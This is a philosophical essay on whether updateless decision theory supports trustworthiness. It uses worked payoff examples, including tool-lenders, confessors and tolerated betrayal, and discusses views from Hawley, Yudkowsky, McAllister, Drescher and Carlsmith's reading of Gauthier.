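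Katherine Hawley thinks that trusting someone to do something means believing that they are committed to doing it and will do it. Their reasons for doing it don't matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* explains her view with a colleague who regularly brings too much lunch to work. You may come to rely on the leftovers, but the colleague has made no commitment to feed you, so it is not a matter of trust. A hitchhiker who promises to pay and then pays is trustworthy by Hawley's standard, however selfish she is.

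However, the actions that updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends don't always match the commitments an agent has made. UDT can recommend that a hitchhiker pay the driver who rescued her even if she was unconscious at the time and promised nothing. In other cases she has made a promise, and UDT recommends breaking it because nobody's prediction depended on whether she would keep it.

Trustworthiness may involve more than keeping commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Andrew Kirton, in which sailors from a sunken ship were struggling in the water while their officers sat in lifeboats. The sailors trusted their rescuers to ignore a standing commitment to save officers first. When the rescuers kept that commitment, one of the sailors felt betrayed. The rescuers' obligation to him seems to have come from his dependence on them.

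Several philosophers, including Karen Jones, Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit, think a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to do what he is counting on her to do. An updateless agent's reason is instead that someone acted on a forecast of what she would do. People who count on us have usually formed some expectation of us, so both reasons tend to be present, but sometimes a person counts on us without having acted on a forecast.

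### Trusters the theory leaves out

Suppose a man lends his power tools to anyone who asks. Using them is worth $50 to a borrower, and she could then sell them for another $150. He would have lent them to her whatever her policy was, so a selfish updateless borrower sells them. She would return them only if she thought there was more than a 75% chance that he would have turned away someone who meant to sell them.

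A young child who gives a stranger his savings to look after trusts as indiscriminately as the man with the tools. Sometimes an adult's prediction protects the child. Parents choosing a babysitter try to judge how she will treat their son, so her policy towards him affects whether she gets the job. Under UDT, she should therefore treat him well, even though the boy himself has predicted nothing. A lost child at a railway station lacks this protection because no adult has judged the stranger he turns to.

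Most people do not take advantage of someone who trusts everyone alike. In an essay about what it would take to make someone break their word, Yudkowsky recalls a former economist who sold bagels by leaving baskets of them in offices with a cashbox. People paid for 89% of what they took. He could judge an office as a whole but not each person in it, and anyone could have taken a bagel without paying. His customers may have been honest by habit or worried that their colleagues would see them, but few can have been thinking about his forecast of whether they would pay.

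UDT also gives little protection against a trustee who is good at faking the signs of honesty. If she could learn to fake them perfectly, UDT would recommend doing so whenever learning was less of a burden than being honest, and a naturally gifted actor wouldn't need to learn. Carlsmith makes a related point about Gauthier's theory, in which people also have to be hard to fool for others to have a reason to treat them well. On that theory, a clumsy con artist may owe Bob moral treatment while a skilful one doesn't. Carlsmith asks whether getting better at hiding one's intentions can really free someone from blame so directly.

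The actor has some reason to give up her gift for hiding her intentions if other people know about it. Suppose being trusted is worth $100 to her and honouring that trust costs her $50. If people can't read her and trust her 30% of the time, a policy of betraying them earns her $30 on average. If she could let them see her real intentions, they might trust her 90% of the time, and a policy of honouring their trust would earn her $45 on average. She would then do better to become readable and honest. But if people trusted her more than 45% of the time without being able to read her, she would do better to stay unreadable and betray them.

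UDT also gives little protection to someone whose trust is worth little to the person he trusts, even if he is a good judge of character. Suppose an old man gives a helper the key to his house. The job is worth $5 to her, and she could steal $500 as well. A wealthy client offers another helper a job worth $5,000, and she could also steal $500. If both employers always hire honest people, then under UDT the old man's helper should be honest only if he turns away more than 99% of would-be thieves. The client needs to turn away only a little more than one in eleven. The old man therefore has to be a much better judge of character than the client, although the theft would probably hurt him more.

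Sometimes judging an agent's character perfectly does not protect you from it. In another of Carlsmith's cases about Big and Little, each man can give the other two happy days, but Big can have three by burning Little alive. Little knows exactly what Big is like, but Big does not need his trust to do this.

One might reply that before Big knew which of the two men he was, he would have wanted a rule against burning people. Carlsmith answers that a theory starting from self-interest has to explain why Big should return to that standpoint rather than any other. An updateless Big judges policies by his prior, but if he is selfish, his utility function is about what happens to Big, so he gives weight to the lives Big might have had and not to Little's.

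### Betrayal that the truster tolerates

In these examples the truster is naive, easy to deceive or poor. But an updateless agent may also have reason to betray a truster who is none of these. Suppose the truster gains 10 if the agent honours his trust and loses 100 if she betrays him. She gains 10 from being trusted. Betraying him would bring her another 5 in 95% of cases and another 200 in the remaining 5%. He can read her policy perfectly, but he can't tell beforehand which case will arise.

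| Trustee's policy | Truster's average if he trusts her | Does he trust her? | Trustee's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honour | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Betray only when it brings 200 | 4.5 | Yes | 20 |
| Always betray | −100 | No | 0 |

If she betrays him only when it brings her 200, he gains 10 in 95% of cases and loses 100 in the rest. His average is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, which is better than nothing, so he still trusts her. She averages 10 + 10 = 20, twice what she would get by being honest. Under UDT, she should therefore betray him one time in twenty, and knowing her policy perfectly does not protect him from this.

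To make her honest, he would have to trust people with this policy less than half as often as he trusts people who always honour. If he has no better option, he has no reason to turn them away. But if somebody else offers him a deal worth 6, he does have a reason, because he expects only 4.5 from dealing with them. So how faithful an updateless agent is to him can depend on his other options, even if nothing about the agent or their dealings changes.

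Having an alternative doesn't guarantee that she will be completely honest with him either. She could offer to pay him a little over 30 whenever she betrays him, which would bring his average just above 6 and leave her with about 18.5. If no payment could make up for his loss, she could betray him in seven out of ten of the tempting cases, provided he can read only the odds of betrayal. He would then average 6.15 and she would average 17.

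Christiano's integrity rule also lets a large enough benefit outweigh a promise, and many people would accept some such exceptions. But a decent person who broke her word for a gain of 200 would probably want to compensate the truster, who is left 110 worse off than if she had kept it. If she paid him 110 each time, he would average 10, as he would with someone completely faithful, and she would average 14.5. A selfish updateless agent pays him nothing if he will accept an average of 4.5.

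Hawley's 2019 chapter, *Trustworthiness*, describes trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which takes caution in making them as well as diligence in keeping them. On this account, whether she is trustworthy depends on what she told him. If she promised to honour his trust without exception, she breaks her word one time in twenty, but if she said she would honour it unless betrayal was worth 200 to her, she never breaks it. A truster who can read her policy gains nothing from a bigger promise, so the agent may as well make the accurate one.

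Hawley limits how far someone can avoid being untrustworthy by promising less. Friendship and work involve meta-commitments, her term for commitments to take on further commitments. A friend who demanded something in return for every promise would fail to meet one of these, even if she never broke a promise.

### A price or a binding?

The trustee in this example can be bought for 200. In an October 2008 essay, according to a summary posted by MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Prices or Bindings?*, Yudkowsky asked whether ethical rules are just actions with a high cost attached, or bindings that hold whatever the cost. He quotes the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte: "I would not break my word even to save humanity." Other writers have found this absurd or self-righteous, but Yudkowsky thinks it makes sense.

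His argument starts in the confessional. A serial killer tells a priest that he has murdered six people and plans to kill more. Yudkowsky thinks the priest should not report him. The killer came only because priests never break the seal of the confessional, and his coming gives the priest a chance to talk him out of it. A psychiatrist might break confidence just this once, and the killer knows it. (A reader pointed out that the law requires psychiatrists to report such plans if they believe them.)

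Yudkowsky then imagines a secular confessor whose visitor says he will wipe out humanity tomorrow with something he made in his laboratory. Yudkowsky compares this to a single prisoner's dilemma in which the other player has already cooperated because he expected you to do the same, and says it isn't obvious that you should defect. The confessor also has to *look* trustworthy, and the visitor can work out that a sign is poor evidence if an untrustworthy person could copy it. Yudkowsky suggests that confessors might one day take their oath under a brain scan.

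The argument depends on how well would-be killers predict their confessors. Suppose a priest who never tells dissuades one killer in ten, and the police would stop nine in ten of those a priest reported. Silence then prevents more murders only if killers are more than nine times as likely to confess to a priest who never tells as to one who would report them. That may be true of careful killers who know the Church's rules. If killers confessed mostly on impulse, a priest who reported them would save more people.

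The same ratio applies whether six lives are at stake or everyone's, which supports Yudkowsky's claim that raising the stakes does not change the logic. The danger that tempts the priest to talk also makes it valuable for the killer to come to him. Greater danger raises the temptation and the value by the same factor, so the priest should keep silent however great the danger. The earlier trustee, by contrast, could gain up to 200 from betrayal, while being trusted was worth only 10 to her.

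UDT supports an absolute rule in cases like this, but only towards people who would otherwise have stayed away. If a drunk man tells the secular confessor about the laboratory without considering what the confessor will do, the rule did not affect his decision to come, and an updateless confessor calls the police. One reader of the essay described this as breaking your word to people who aren't smart enough to realise that you will. Another found the arrangement unstable, because people who think they are smart enough can't be sure that they are. A cautious killer might therefore avoid a confessor who makes such exceptions, in case one applies to him. That is a good reason for the rule to cover everyone, but only if visitors know about the exceptions and worry about them.

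### The updateless agent as a deontologist

A deontologist thinks that some acts are right or wrong whatever their consequences. If an updateless agent thought this way, she might seem closer to someone with a binding. McAllister suggests as much in *UDT agents as deontologists*, using counterfactual mugging. The agent has handed over $100 because of a coin toss that could have gone the other way, and it knows that nothing good will come of this. McAllister asks what it could be thinking and describes three possibilities:

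- It regards all the possible worlds as equally real and acts for the sake of all of them.
- It believes that only one world is actual but still cares about the others.
- It cares only about the actual world, and all it wants there is to do the right thing. "Right" means whatever scores highest on a fixed function that its builders gave it.

McAllister develops the last of these. The function includes the builders' probabilities as part of what makes an act right, and the agent does not treat them as beliefs about what might be true. Such an agent is content after paying the $100 because it has done what it cares about.

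On this picture, the hitchhiker at the cash machine doesn't need to imagine versions of herself dying in the desert or ask what paying will gain her. She pays because it is the right thing to do in town, and this may help her with people who prefer to trust someone who doesn't calculate.

Readers objected that any agent could be described this way, since one can always say that it wants to do whatever its program selects. One imagined an agent that always takes the first option it hears but has human feelings about the result, so its choices would have nothing to do with what makes it happy. McAllister answered that the description is only a way of understanding updateless agents and changes nothing in UDT itself.

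That answer also limits how far the idea can support trust. A human deontologist's rule might be "keep your promises", whereas an updateless agent's rule is to follow the policy with the highest expected utility. In the example of tolerated betrayal, the agent is "right" to betray when betrayal brings 200. She may do so with a clear conscience, but the truster still loses 100.

### From choice to the Golden Rule

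The computer scientist Gary Drescher, whom Yudkowsky and Soares credit with the problem of two transparent boxes, hoped to show much more with this kind of reasoning. In *Good and Real*, he argues that genuine choices, including ethical ones, are possible in a mechanical universe. He gave a shorter version of the argument in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*.

Drescher begins with a choice about the distant past. If physics is deterministic, the universe a billion years ago either was or was not in a state that would lead to his right hand being up now. If he wants it to have been in such a state, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it does not change or cause anything in the past, but he has as much choice about that past fact as he has about his hand, because the universe would not have been in such a state unless his hand were up now. Drescher concludes that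 it can make sense to act for the sake of something you cannot cause, and he uses this to defend taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem.

He then turns to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get $99 if they cooperate and $1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Each player is perfectly rational and knows that the other is too. Both will therefore reach the same conclusion about which choice is correct, so each should cooperate.

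The person you help doesn't have to be the person who helps you. Your decision about whether to help a stranger may mirror someone else's decision about whether to help you, even if that person never hears what you did, and even if you already know that they helped. Drescher says this begins to sound like the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would like to be treated.

If this worked, it could give an agent a reason to keep faith even with people who had not predicted what it would do. A woman holding the savings of a child who had made no prediction about her could reason that her choice mirrors the choices of everyone who will have her at their mercy, including the nurses who will look after her in old age.

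Drescher offers intuitive examples instead of a formal theory, and says that, as far as he knows, nobody has satisfactorily shown that the argument still works for people who are less than perfectly rational. With his payoffs, the link between the players' choices can be weak, since cooperating is better if it makes the other player's cooperation just over one percentage point more likely. But there has to be some link, and it weakens as other people become more reliably decent. Most nurses, for example, look after their patients out of kindness, habit or professional duty, and would do the same whatever a selfish woman concluded about a child's savings.

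Other readers had doubts about the central idea. A review of the book, also titled *Good and Real*, says that Drescher did not make it intuitive to the reviewer, at least on first reading, to act for the sake of something you know is already so. A critic who had talked to him at length thought Drescher was trying to get far too much "ought" out of decision theory.

### The wrong kind of reason

Even if Drescher's argument covered everyone, it would base each person's decency on their own goals. Carlsmith raises this problem for Gauthier. In his example, someone who cares about nobody else beats up a homeless man for fun and gets away with it. According to Gauthier, the attacker has made a mistake, because he would have done better overall as someone who kept to the terms that rational people would agree on. Carlsmith compares this mistake to failing to save enough for retirement. The victim's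 suffering matters only because it helps explain why the *attacker* has lost out. Yet guilt seems to be about the person we have hurt, and we don't blame people for neglecting their pensions the way we blame them for an assault.

He illustrates this with a machine that has no consciousness but has much to offer its partners. It strongly prefers that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. On Gauthier's theory, we have the same kind of reason to keep gummy bears out of that patch as we have not to beat up a homeless man.

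Baier's complaint also applies to the selfish updateless hitchhiker. If the driver asks why she paid him, she can mention that he saved her life or trusted her only to explain why it was to her advantage to be a payer. In practice, Carlsmith notes, someone with only this kind of reason will look for chances to do less, and will make other people worse at judging character if that benefits her.

Carlsmith once thought the objection was more or less decisive, but he now finds it less convincing. Many philosophers believe that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person cares about. They can't give someone who doesn't care about the homeless man a reason to leave him in peace, whereas Gauthier at least tries to find one. His theory also allows anyone who does care about the man to leave him in peace for that reason alone.

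UDT allows this too, because it is a rule for choosing and leaves open what to value. A grateful hitchhiker has two reasons to pay the driver, her gratitude and the argument about policies, and accepting the argument does not make her gratitude less real. If she would have paid him out of gratitude alone, he is right to trust her good will.

An agent with good will also has a reason to keep faith in cases where UDT alone gives a selfish agent none. A woman who cares about a child gives him back his savings, whether or not he predicted that she would. In the example of tolerated betrayal, she need only care about the truster's losses a twentieth as much as her own to resist the everyday temptation, which would bring her 5 and cost him 110. The rare temptation would bring her 200 and cost him 110, so she would betray him even if she cared about him as much as herself. To resist it, she would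 also have to value keeping faith for its own sake at more than 90.

A selfish agent who could choose her own values would have no reason to acquire that value for this truster, who tolerates the betrayal. She would acquire only enough good will to satisfy the people who can inspect it. But human beings can't adjust their feelings so finely. Someone who becomes loyal to perceptive friends will probably be kinder to children too. Gauthier expected people who gain from working together to come to care about one another, like musicians in an orchestra. Carlsmith adds that anyone who spends a lot of time working out what other people want may find it easier to start caring about it. Both claims are about human psychology, and an agent built differently might stay as selfish as it started.

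The argument from prediction can also help when good will is not enough to make an agent keep her word. Suppose the hitchhiker is fond of the driver, but they quarrel on the way into town, and by the time they arrive she cares about him only enough to give up $200, not the $1,000 fare. If he rescued her because he had judged that she would pay even after a quarrel, she still has the updateless reason to pay him in full. If he gives a lift to everyone he meets, her only reason to pay is her remaining good will, so she leaves without paying.
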